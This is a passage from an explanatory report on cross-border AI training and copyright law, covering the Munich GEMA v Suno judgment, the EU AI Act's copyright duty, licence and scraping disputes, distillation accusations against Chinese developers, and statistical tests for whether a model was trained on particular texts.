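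Even for collecting societies, this part of the ruling may not last. Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex, writes on his blog TechnoLlama that he agrees with most of the judgment but does not think the jurisdiction argument "will survive scrutiny".

The same court had already ruled for GEMA against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. That case concerned song lyrics by nine German authors, according to Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026). The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced them for users. The Suno ruling uses most of the same reasoning about memorisation but extends it to training in another country. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* describes it as the first European ruling on AI training in the United States. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, so the reasoning that the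 two rulings share is under review.

### Finding the songs in the weights

GEMA's employees and lawyers gave Suno's generator the title of each song, its original lyrics and a musical style, but did not specify a melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They repeated the same prompt until they had a close match, which took 176 attempts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 for "Big in Japan". The other songs took 14, 12, 8 and 4 attempts.

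The court compared these outputs with the originals and inferred that the model had memorised the songs, partly because of how the software works. Suno's model always computes the same result from the same input and internal state. A separate selection step then adds randomness, which is why one prompt can yield 176 different songs. The court reasoned that if a recognisable "Atemlos" is among them, the probabilities that produced it were already fixed in the model. It did not matter that the process had discarded much of the detail in the recordings, because MP3 and JPEG files also discard detail and are still copies.

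The lyrics in the prompt weaken this inference, because they fix the number of syllables in a line and influence its rhythm, so some resemblance would arise anyway. GEMA also documented the most strikingly similar outputs, and the best of 176 attempts may come close to a simple pop tune by luck. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for a song that appeared within four attempts. A good control would be to run the same procedure on similar songs that the developer had not used in training. Suno admitted that the songs were in its training data, so GEMA did not have to prove this from outside, which is the hardest part of most such cases.

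The judges compared the music themselves and refused Suno's request for an expert. They discussed alternating bass figures and a major sixth that had been replaced by a minor sixth, and concluded that a listener would still recognise the originals. An appeal court could reasonably ask for outside evidence on that point.

The court found that the model contained the songs and that Suno had stored the model in Germany on edge servers, which are computers placed near users to speed up a service. Each stored model was a reproduction of the songs under German law, so the court did not need to consider what had happened in America. A developer could avoid this part of the ruling by moving its servers out of Germany.

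Suno relied on Germany's text and data mining exception and lost for two independent reasons. First, the exception covers copying for analysis, and the judges held that a song left inside the finished model serves no further analysis. They added that if developers cannot yet prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works. Second, Suno lacked lawful access because it had broken through YouTube's rolling cipher, and YouTube had reserved its rights in its robots.txt file and terms of use. The first reason has a wider effect, because a company that collects its data lawfully and respects opt-outs would still fall outside the exception if its model memorised a work.

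The London and Munich courts had different evidence when they reached apparently contradictory rulings on whether a model contains its training data. GEMA showed the judges recognisable songs, while Getty argued that it did not need to show copies in the weights. A court in either country could follow both rulings by holding that some models contain copies of some works.

### American fair use before German judges

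Under the territorial principle, American law governed the copying in America, so the Munich judges applied all four fair use factors themselves. They found that Suno's use was not transformative because its system generates copies of the works it was trained on. The songs were highly creative, and Suno had used complete recordings. The judges treated Suno's output as a market substitute for the originals, at least in light music. In their view, *Bartz* and *Kadrey* did not help Suno because the outputs in those cases had not reproduced the authors' books.

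That distinction is fair, but the evidence of market harm is the weakest part of the analysis. The court noted that Suno's service had 2.21 million visitors in one month of 2024, and considered the effect on the market evident even if only one prompt in 176 produced a similar song. However, that rate comes from prompts containing the full lyrics of "Atemlos", which few visitors type in. Someone who asks for an unrelated song will not get a substitute for "Atemlos". Guadamuz similarly argues that people who want to hear "Forever Young" for free go to YouTube or Spotify. Record companies including Universal and Sony are suing Suno in the United States, where the courts will rule authoritatively on fair use.

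### What the Munich court ordered

The judgment of 31 July 2026 contains four injunctions against Suno:

- It must stop copying the six works in the United States to train its model.
- It must stop storing them in the model, as parameters or in any other form.
- It must stop offering a model that contains them in Germany.
- It must stop distributing adaptations of them through the generator's output.

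The court can fine Suno up to €250,000 for each violation, or impose detention of up to six months. GEMA may enforce the injunctions before the judgment is final if it deposits €150,000 as security for each. Suno must also disclose the extent of its infringements and the revenue from them since 1 July 2023, and it owes damages that the court has not yet calculated. Once the judgment is final, GEMA may publish the orders at Suno's expense in the business section of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

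GEMA won only part of its case. The orders on disclosure and damages cover only three of the works and the chorus of a fourth. The court also rejected a claim under the right of making available, which applies when people can get a work at a time of their choosing, because a user may need 176 attempts to get one. However, the judges reached much the same result through a broader right of communication to the public. Guadamuz reports that the claim about offering the model failed altogether, but PPC Land and Simmons & Simmons both report that it succeeded under the broader right, which fits the third injunction.

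The injunctions differ considerably in how much they depend on events abroad. Suno can obey the third by withdrawing its service from Germany, and the court can check whether it has. The first covers what engineers do in America, which may have no visible effect in Germany. Guadamuz does not expect an American court to enforce it, and without that GEMA would have to rely on whatever pressure German fines put on Suno.

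Suno may appeal, but no appeal had been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. The court declined Suno's request to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice because it considered existing case law sufficient. In August, Suno announced a licensing deal with the German music company BMG. GEMA had launched a licensed training dataset of around 178,000 sound files shortly before the judgment.

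### A copyright condition for the EU market

Under Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs from text and data mining. Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, extends this to every such company, wherever the copying for training took place. The stated aim is to stop developers gaining an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere.

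João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the recital creates more confusion than clarity, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025). His objection starts from the territorial principle. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which does not govern copying in California. A developer that trains only in California therefore breaks no EU copyright rule by ignoring the newspaper's opt-out, so a policy of complying with EU copyright law would not seem to require honoring it. The recital implies otherwise, but recitals are not binding in themselves and cannot add a duty that the article does not contain.

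One reply is that Article 53 regulates products. The EU often sets conditions on how people make goods abroad if they want to sell them in Europe. Its deforestation rules, for example, bar timber from land cleared after a certain date, even if the clearing was legal locally. Similarly, American copyright law still governs training in California, and the company takes on the EU's condition only if it chooses to sell in the EU. This refutes the idea that the EU lacks the power to impose such a duty, but whether it has used that power depends on the article's wording.

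Defenders of the recital can point out that Article 53 mentions opt-outs separately. A developer can identify and respect a robots.txt file wherever its computers are, even if copyright law would let it ignore the file. If the duty covered only training inside the EU, it would also have little effect, since developers train most of the largest models elsewhere. The defenders' reading fits the purpose of the Act better, though Quintais's is closer to the phrase about complying with EU copyright law. No court has decided between them.

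Whichever reading prevails, the newspaper cannot sue under Article 53. The European Commission enforces it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A better policy also would not remove articles from the weights of a model that a developer has already trained.

Developers cannot use the Act as a defence to copyright claims either. Suno argued in Munich that it did not need a licence because it complied with Article 53, but the court rejected this because it would have left rightsholders without recourse. The court also found that signing the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models does not establish compliance with copyright law. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they meet the Act's requirements.

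### Like Company and the limits of EU copyright

The EU's Court of Justice has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news sites, sued Google over the chatbot Gemini, and a Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training. Maciej Szpunar, one of the Court's advocates general, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. Advocates general are independent advisers who propose a ruling before the judges deliberate. Their opinions do not bind the Court, but it often follows them.

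The right at issue is separate from ordinary copyright. EU law gives it to press publishers established in a member state, and it covers the online use of their publications. The article that Like Company used as its example was about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, the chatbot described a 25-metre-long pool that the article did not mention.

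Szpunar advises the Court not to answer the training questions. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of them. He still discusses training for completeness, including whether EU law can protect works against training outside the Union (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

This discussion has little legal weight. Szpunar treats the question as hypothetical, and says that on such matters he will sometimes express "a provisional view only", which he may refine in later cases. If the judges follow his advice, they will decide the case without ruling on foreign training, and will not consider the Munich court's approach until another national court refers the question to them.

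The Advocate General's views on the text and data mining exception affect what an owner would gain if EU law did reach training abroad. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports that he considers training generally permitted under the exception. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes two conditions. The developer may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection. It must also respect machine-readable opt-outs, including robots.txt and Google's opt-out setting, Google-Extended. A reservation in a website's terms of use could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

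Winning the territorial argument would therefore achieve very little for a newspaper that left its articles open to crawlers and never opted out. A newspaper with a paywall or an opt-out has something to gain, but it would still have to find out whether the developer respected its choice. For that, Szpunar refers to the summary of training data that the AI Act requires developers to publish.

Szpunar's view is more favourable to developers than the Munich court's, though the two may be compatible. He describes what is generally permitted, and the Munich case involved a developer that had broken a technical lock and a model that reproduced the works. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) go further than Szpunar in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google. They argue that training is not reproduction, because it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected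 expression. Their description fits most works in most models, but it is hard to apply to a book or song that a model reproduces almost whole.

Szpunar was more willing to find infringement in a chatbot's answers. Gemini can answer a question by looking up web pages and drawing on them (retrieval-augmented generation). He regards this as an online use of the articles, which the press publishers' right can cover without violating the territorial principle. The use may infringe if the chatbot bypassed a paywall or a block on scraping, or if the answer doesn't just repeat facts, which anyone may do, but follows the article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. Like Company's own example probably does not infringe by that test, since the details that Gemini invented were not in the article.

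It is less clear how strong the link with the EU must be. In an earlier case, *Grand Production*, Szpunar suggested that a member state's copyright law could apply to an online retransmission of a television channel that was accessible there, even if the broadcaster had aimed the channel at viewers outside the EU. The referring court withdrew the case before judgment. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* contrasts this view with recent EU legislation, which seems to apply only to services that target people in the EU. A chatbot with paying subscribers in Hungary would satisfy both tests.

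A newspaper in A can avoid most of the difficulties of a claim over training by suing over the model's answers instead. The users are in A, the newspaper can save the answers as evidence, and it does not matter where the developer trained the model. But a court that upholds the claim will order the developer to stop retrieving or repeating the articles, which the developer can do without changing the weights.

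## Licence terms, contracts and bans on training from outputs

Unlike a claim for copyright infringement, a claim for breach of contract need not depend on where the developer made its copies. If a developer in B has promised the newspaper not to train on its articles, training on them anywhere breaks that promise, and the developer cannot simply plead fair use, which is a defence to copyright claims. But the newspaper can bring a contract claim only against someone who made the promise.

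### Property rights and promises

Copyright is a property right, so it holds even against people who have never heard of the owner. A licence is permission to do something that a property right would otherwise forbid, so a licensee who ignores its conditions may be infringing copyright as well as breaking a contract. In *Jacobsen v Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court accepted this argument from a developer of free model-railway software after a company ignored his attribution terms. A data owner with no property right can use the same wording and call it a licence, but it has only a contract.

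Suppose the newspaper supplies its archive to a media-analysis company on terms that forbid AI training. The archive contains articles, readers' comments and a table of local election results. The company sells a copy to a data broker without passing on the ban. The broker sells it to a developer in B, which trains a model on it.

The newspaper can sue the media-analysis company for breach, if the company is still solvent. It has no contract with the developer, so any claim against the developer depends on the material:

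- The newspaper owns the copyright in its articles and can sue over them, though B's law may excuse the training.
- Readers own the copyright in their comments. The newspaper probably has only a non-exclusive licence to publish them, which gives it no right to sue for infringement.
- Nobody owns the election results, which are bare facts. The EU has a separate right for people who invest heavily in compiling a database, but it covers only what happens inside the EU.

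The original term covered all three. The newspaper could have required the media-analysis company to impose the same term on any buyer, but if the company ignored that requirement too, the newspaper would only have a second claim against the same company. Many legal systems also allow a claim against an outsider who knowingly induces a breach of contract. A developer that bought the archive in good faith has not done so, and a warning letter sent after training comes too late to change that.

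Reddit sued SerpApi, a company it accuses of scraping Reddit's content for sale to the AI company Perplexity. It relied mainly on an American law against circumventing technical protection, which applies even to parties that have no contract with the plaintiff. In July 2026 a Manhattan judge let most of the case continue, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

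### Datasets for research only

ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures, was the standard training set for computer vision in the 2010s. Researchers who download it agree to use it "only for non-commercial research and educational purposes". The ImageNet team does not own the copyright in the pictures, so this term is purely contractual. Torchvision, a popular software library, lets anyone download model weights trained on ImageNet, with a warning that the dataset's terms may apply. A company that uses those weights in a product may never have agreed to ImageNet's terms.

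A non-commercial term is stronger when the licensor owns the copyright, but courts may read it narrowly. The American publisher Great Minds released its school materials under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, and sued FedEx for charging schools to photocopy them. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled for FedEx because the schools' own use was non-commercial and they were free to hire a copy shop. By that reasoning, a university could probably pay a cloud company to train a model on such material. A company that sells the resulting model would have a weaker defence.

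A developer also does not need a licence for copying that the law already allows. If training is fair use in B, the developer can ignore the non-commercial condition, unless it separately agreed to follow that condition.

Under Article 7 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a contract cannot stop research organisations from carrying out text and data mining on works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Britain has a similar rule for non-commercial research. The directive does not protect commercial developers in this way.

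### Website terms against scraping

Reddit's user agreement allows some crawling but states that "scraping the Services without Reddit's prior written consent is prohibited". To enforce such a term, a site must first show that the scraper agreed to it. In January 2024 a California federal court found that Meta's terms did not bar the Israeli company Bright Data from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out.

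Even a scraper that agreed to the terms may have a defence in the United States, where federal copyright law overrides (preempts) some state-law claims, including contract claims. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that appeals courts disagree about when this happens. The Second Circuit has held that copyright law can preempt a contract claim over scraping, while the Seventh Circuit and others consider contract and copyright claims too different for preemption.

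X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for scraping posts and selling them. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed all of X's claims in May 2024. X tried again with new allegations, which he ruled on that November in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024). X had only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, yet it wanted to stop others copying them. Alsup held that copyright law overrode the claims over scraping and selling, because X's terms interfered with users' right to decide who may copy their posts, prevented fair uses, and restricted the use of facts that the Copyright Act leaves free. He compared X to a historian who fills a manuscript with other people's quotations and facts. The historian may have a claim against someone who gained unlawful access to the manuscript, but not against someone who only copies the quotations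 and facts.

X could go ahead with its claims about access. It alleged that Bright Data used fake accounts and millions of rotating internet addresses to get round X's limits, and that scrapers forced X to spend more than $100 million a year on extra servers. A website therefore has a stronger case against a scraper for how it got in than for what it copied.

The law firm Skadden (2024) stresses that X's non-exclusive licence was an important factor in the ruling. The newspaper could distinguish its case from X's for its articles, because it owns them, but not for the readers' comments.

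A March 2026 ruling from the same federal district was more favourable to websites. Reddit had sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, in a California state court for breach of its user agreement and on four related grounds, none of them copyright. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. Under the test described in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2026), copyright law preempts a state claim if the material falls within the subject matter of copyright and the right claimed is equivalent to one that copyright gives. Judge Trina Thompson found that Reddit's posts met the first condition, but that its claims did not meet the second because they involved something more, such as breach of the rules on access and of privacy promises to users. She sent the case back to the state court.

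Thompson's order decided only which court would hear the case. Its statement that Reddit's agreement binds Anthropic rests on Reddit's allegations, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. The order also does not flatly contradict Alsup's ruling, which relied on conflict preemption. Under that doctrine, a claim can fail because it frustrates the purpose of the Copyright Act, even if it passes the test Thompson applied. Anthropic can probably still raise that argument in state court.

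European law is more favourable to website owners on this point. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a Dutch price-comparison site took flight data from Ryanair's website after accepting terms that forbade it. The EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the database right protects a database, EU database law does not prevent its owner from restricting use by contract. Ryanair could rely on its terms because it had no property right in the data, which is the reverse of Alsup's reasoning.

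### Licences on models

Developers also attach terms to their models. Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium forbids using the model or its outputs "to create or improve any foundational generative AI model". Meta's Llama 2 licence had a similar term, which Meta dropped with Llama 3.1.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that model licences have much legal force. Copyright protects creative expression, and a court might regard weights as purely functional and therefore unprotected. A licence would then be at most a contract, and somebody who downloads the weights from an unofficial copy may not have agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone to court over its terms by December 2024, although people had openly broken them, for example by using open image models to make sexual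 images of real people without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued some of the websites involved, but under California's consumer protection law rather than the licences.

Some licences exclude whole regions. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2, released in 2024, grants no rights in the models that can process images to people who live in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. The policy makes an exception for end users of products that contain the models. If copyright protects the weights, a French company that runs one of these models without permission is infringing. If copyright does not protect them, Meta would have to prove that the company had accepted the terms. No court is known to have ruled on such an exclusion.

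The closest precedent is a lawsuit over ordinary software. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity, sued the television maker Vizio under the GPL, a licence that requires companies to share their source code when they distribute the software. The charity, which had not written the software, sued only in contract and asked for an order to release the code. Vizio failed to have the case treated as a copyright matter, as Meeker (2024) describes in *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues*. If the charity's theory succeeds, it will help against companies that accept a licence by distributing a product, but not against a stranger who never accepted one.

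### The dispute over distillation

The largest cross-border dispute over such terms concerns distillation. OpenAI's 2023 terms forbade customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and other developers have similar rules. Anthropic also bars people in China from using Claude (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026), with about 13 million from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek.

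Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, took up the complaint in September. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is legitimate in itself, but say the companies broke the American developers' terms of use and got round their regional restrictions. They describe whole teams of engineers sharing premium subscriptions, and a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from.

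Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5, released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but a defence lawyer would question the dates.

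China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the allegations were groundless and had no legal basis. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers. The point about common practice is fair, but it does not address the accusation about fake accounts and proxies. The charge of double standards is harder to dismiss. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint with its settlement with authors over pirated books. In the Reddit case, Anthropic had also argued that a website's terms on scraping were really a copyright matter. If courts widely accepted that argument, it would weaken Anthropic's own terms.

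No American developer is known to have sued a Chinese company over distillation. A developer that sued would face a stronger form of Alsup's objection, because X's users own their posts, while a model's output may belong to nobody. Henderson and Lemley point out that several developers disclaim ownership of outputs, or assign it to the user, while forbidding the user to train on them. They also expect bans on building competing products to face antitrust problems. A claim over fake accounts or a regional block would probably have a better chance, since it concerns access. But the damages might be little more than unpaid fees, which could be far less than the distilled model is worth.

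The American developer would also have to identify who made the promise. If a transfer station opened the account, the Chinese developer behind it may have no contract with the American one, just as the developer in B had none with the newspaper. The American developer would then have to show that the Chinese developer knowingly induced the transfer station's breach. Users also often post chatbot answers online, and the American developer has no contract claim against a company that trains on those posts, because that company has broken no promise.

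That leaves mostly practical measures. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have been sharing information about suspected distillation through an industry body since early 2026. The agencies recommend this too, along with better detection and subtle changes to the answers sent to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. An honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why. RTTNews' *Concerns Raised Over AI Model Theft Campaigns Linked to China* reports that the White House has promised to look for ways to hold foreign companies accountable. None of this would remove what a model has already learned, and nobody can recall the weights of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek has published.

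### Arbitration

A contract can send disputes to private arbitrators instead of a court. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States, China, India and every EU member state, must generally enforce an award that arbitrators made in another member country. A court may refuse on a few grounds, for example if the losing side had no proper notice, the arbitrators decided an issue the agreement didn't cover, or enforcement would violate public policy. It may not refuse merely because the arbitrators got the law wrong. No comparable treaty covers regulators' fines.

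This could matter a lot to a data owner or developer in the United States. Arbitrators might still decide that American copyright law overrides a ban on training, but if they upheld the ban, a Chinese court would not be entitled to reopen the question. A lower Chinese court must also refer the matter upwards and get the approval of the Supreme People's Court before it can refuse to enforce a foreign award.

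The parties have to agree to arbitrate, though, and many standard terms choose courts. Meta's Llama licences give exclusive jurisdiction to the courts of California, and the EU's standard contractual clauses require the courts of a member state. Arbitration would suit the newspaper's contract with the media-analysis company, but it would not bind the unknown buyer at the end of the chain. An award of money is also easier to enforce than an order to delete a dataset or a model, because a local court would have to supervise the deletion.

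No foreign court is publicly known to have enforced an arbitration award in a dispute over AI data. Arbitration is usually confidential, so if a company paid an award without a court enforcing it, there would be no public record.

### The American rule on bulk sensitive data

The United States now requires some data sellers to include a resale ban in their contracts. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) has applied since April 2025, and in full since 6 October 2025 (White & Case, 2026). It covers large collections of sensitive data about Americans, such as genetic data on more than 100 people, biometric data on more than 1,000, or health or financial records on more than 10,000. American companies may not sell such data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to companies and people with specified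 links to them.

An American company may sell the data to a buyer elsewhere, such as a European firm, only if the contract forbids the buyer to resell or license the data to those countries or to companies and people linked to them. A seller that learns of or suspects a breach must report it to the department within 14 days. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) reports that the department has suggested contract wording that gives the buyer a "non-transferable, revocable license". Penalties can reach 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to Law360's *DOJ Poised to Pounce on Data Security Violators*.

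The rule does not turn the contract term into a property right, so if the European firm sells the data to a broker in a fourth country without the term, the broker is not bound by it. But the original seller can no longer ignore a breach just because a lawsuit would cost more than it is worth, since it commits an offence if it knowingly keeps selling without the term and the reports.

In another of the department's examples, the American subsidiary of a company from one of the six countries trains a chatbot on Americans' health data, and the chatbot can reproduce the data in its answers. Selling subscriptions to the parent company is illegal if the subsidiary knew, or should have known, that the parent could extract the data. By the same reasoning, the European buyer would probably breach the resale term by licensing such a chatbot to a Chinese company. If the model did not reveal the data,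 the term would not stop the buyer from training it or selling it to anyone, because the term bans only resale of the data.

The newspaper's readers would get little from a rule like this one, because it excludes data lawfully available to the public in widely distributed media. It therefore does not cover comments that anyone can read on an open website.

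## Testing from outside whether a model was trained on particular data

Suno admitted that it had trained on GEMA's songs. A developer in B is more likely to say nothing, so the newspaper has to work out from the finished model whether it was trained on its articles. If the model reproduces a few hundred words of an article, that largely settles whether the article was in the training data. For most articles, the newspaper will have only statistical evidence that a defence expert can challenge, unless it marked the articles before publishing them.

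### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried it on classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, so learning that someone is in the data reveals that they were in hospital.

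A language model tends to have a lower loss on passages it was trained on than on comparable new ones. The simplest test computes the model's average loss per token on a passage and classifies the passage as used in training if the loss is below a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of used passages that the test correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of unused passages that it wrongly classifies as used. Lowering the threshold reduces both rates.

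Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the developer trained on 1,000 of the 100,000 records tested. The test flags 50 of those 1,000 records and 99 of the 99,000 that the developer did not use. So only 50 of the 149 flagged records, about 34%, were in the training data.

The answer depends heavily on the 1%, which is called the prior. If the prior were 50%, the same positive result would raise the probability that the developer had used the record to 98%. The newspaper would argue for a high prior, since developers crawl news sites heavily, and the developer would argue for a low one. A negative result barely changes the probability, whatever the prior, because this test misses 95% of the records that the developer did use.

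### Why nobody outside can measure the error rate

The 0.1% false positive rate in that example was an assumption. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that a claimant has no sound way to measure it. The rate is the chance that the test would flag the article if the developer had trained the same model without it. To measure it, the claimant would have to train such models and see how often the test flags the article, but an outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data, and training even one more large model costs too much.

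As a substitute, claimants can run the test on articles published after the developer stopped collecting data, which cannot have been in the training set. But those articles cover later events, so the model may predict their text less accurately for that reason alone. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem, but the developer may have last crawled the newspaper a year before its official cutoff. In that case, the articles from just before the cutoff were not in the training set either, and the comparison leaves out the older articles that were.

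Another proposed test compares a published text with drafts that the author never released. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia has many articles about Harry Potter. Publishing a text changes what other people write, and the model may have learned from their writing.

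This also gives the defence an argument in court. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often flag records that closely resemble a training record, as well as the record itself. A developer accused of training on one newspaper's report of a fire could show that the test also flags a rival paper's report of the same fire, which the developer never used.

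A civil court does not need certainty, and an imperfect test can still add to other evidence. But American federal judges consider a method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert testimony, and nobody knows the error rate of these tests.

### Results on language models

Researchers can check these tests on OLMo 2, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes the training data. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 in *OLMo-Detect*. They matched texts used in training with unused ones in vocabulary and, where they could, in quality and date. They scored each test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen used text above a randomly chosen unused one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The best tests averaged 0.68. One of these, among the simplest of the 18, compares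 the model's loss on a text with how far ordinary compression software can shrink it.

When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by up to 0.42. An expert who chooses the comparison texts poorly, or chooses them to skew the result, can therefore change it by more than the training did. Models became easier to test as they grew to 13 billion parameters (weights), but a 32-billion-parameter model was no easier to test than a 13-billion-parameter one.

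Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came close to running the experiment that Zhang and colleagues say an outsider cannot run. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and chose one document from each pair at random to add to the training data. They then repeated a late stage of OLMo 2's training, 50 billion tokens long, on the smallest model in the family. The institute's official run used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, so its model served as a comparison trained without the added documents.

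Training on a document once did leave a trace. When a document was new to the model and was inserted once, it gained more probability than its partner in 85% of pairs. But at a 1% false positive rate, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If 5% of the candidates were really in the training data, only 17% of the flagged documents would be, and if 0.2% were, fewer than 1% would be. The test also relied on the twin, which no claimant will have. Tests that used only the finished model caught at most 1.6%, barely more than chance.

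The model has only a billion parameters, and a larger one might have memorized more of its training data. But the researchers inserted each document at the start of a training window, which probably made the documents easier to detect.

Short posts were an exception. With a separate threshold for each type of text, the test caught 52% of the Stack Exchange posts, and readers' comments are short too. But that figure also depended on the twin. Averaged over all types of text, the detection rate was 16.5% with the twin, 8.2% with a model retrained on the same data in a different order, and 2.8% with the checkpoint saved just before the stage began. That checkpoint is the only one of the three that an outsider could simply download, so 2.8% is the realistic rate for a reader, and it would not support an erasure claim.

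The newspaper is better placed because it has thousands of articles, and small effects add up across them. With the twin, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection in 80% of cases, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With the downloadable checkpoint, it took 87 pairs, which a newspaper could also supply.

Each article must be paired with one that the developer did not use, though, and badly chosen pairs make the test unreliable. Inserting the scientific papers had also raised the probability of other scientific papers that the model never saw, and this increase was larger than the effect of inserting a paper itself. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as used in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing a larger collection would not correct this error.

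If the newspaper is putting its archive online, it could create good comparison articles in advance by withholding a randomly chosen half. The two halves would then differ only by chance, so if the model assigned higher probability to the published half, the developer would have to explain why. Few people write about a council meeting from 1987, so the model would probably have learned little about it from other sources. The newspaper would lose the readers of the withheld articles, and the method doesn't work for articles already online.

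A developer's later work on the model does not hide the evidence. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the steps that turn a raw language model into a chatbot, and 89% of the average effect remained. However, all these tests need the probability that the model assigns to each token. Anybody can compute these probabilities for an open-weight model, but commercial chatbots usually don't reveal them, so for a closed model the newspaper has to rely on what the chatbot writes.

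### What a copied passage proves

A model's word-for-word reproduction of a long passage is stronger evidence that it was trained on the passage than a low loss is, because the text could have continued in so many other ways. According to Zhang and colleagues, the chance that a model produces the passage without having trained on it is at most roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. This limit is much lower for long, unusual passages, which have an enormous number of plausible continuations, but it rises with repeated attempts such as GEMA's.

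The formula fails if the prompt reveals the answer. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues examine an earlier method that searches for a prompt shorter than the target sentence and counts it as extraction if the model produces the sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the method worked for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. But it also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. So success with this method is no evidence that the model memorised anything.

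Their remedy is to run the same procedure on similar texts the model cannot have seen, and to count a result only if it beats the result on those texts. On Wikipedia passages with 10 tokens missing, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 correctly completed 7.5% of those from its training data and about 1.8% of those it had not trained on. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions at that length therefore reflected only good guessing.

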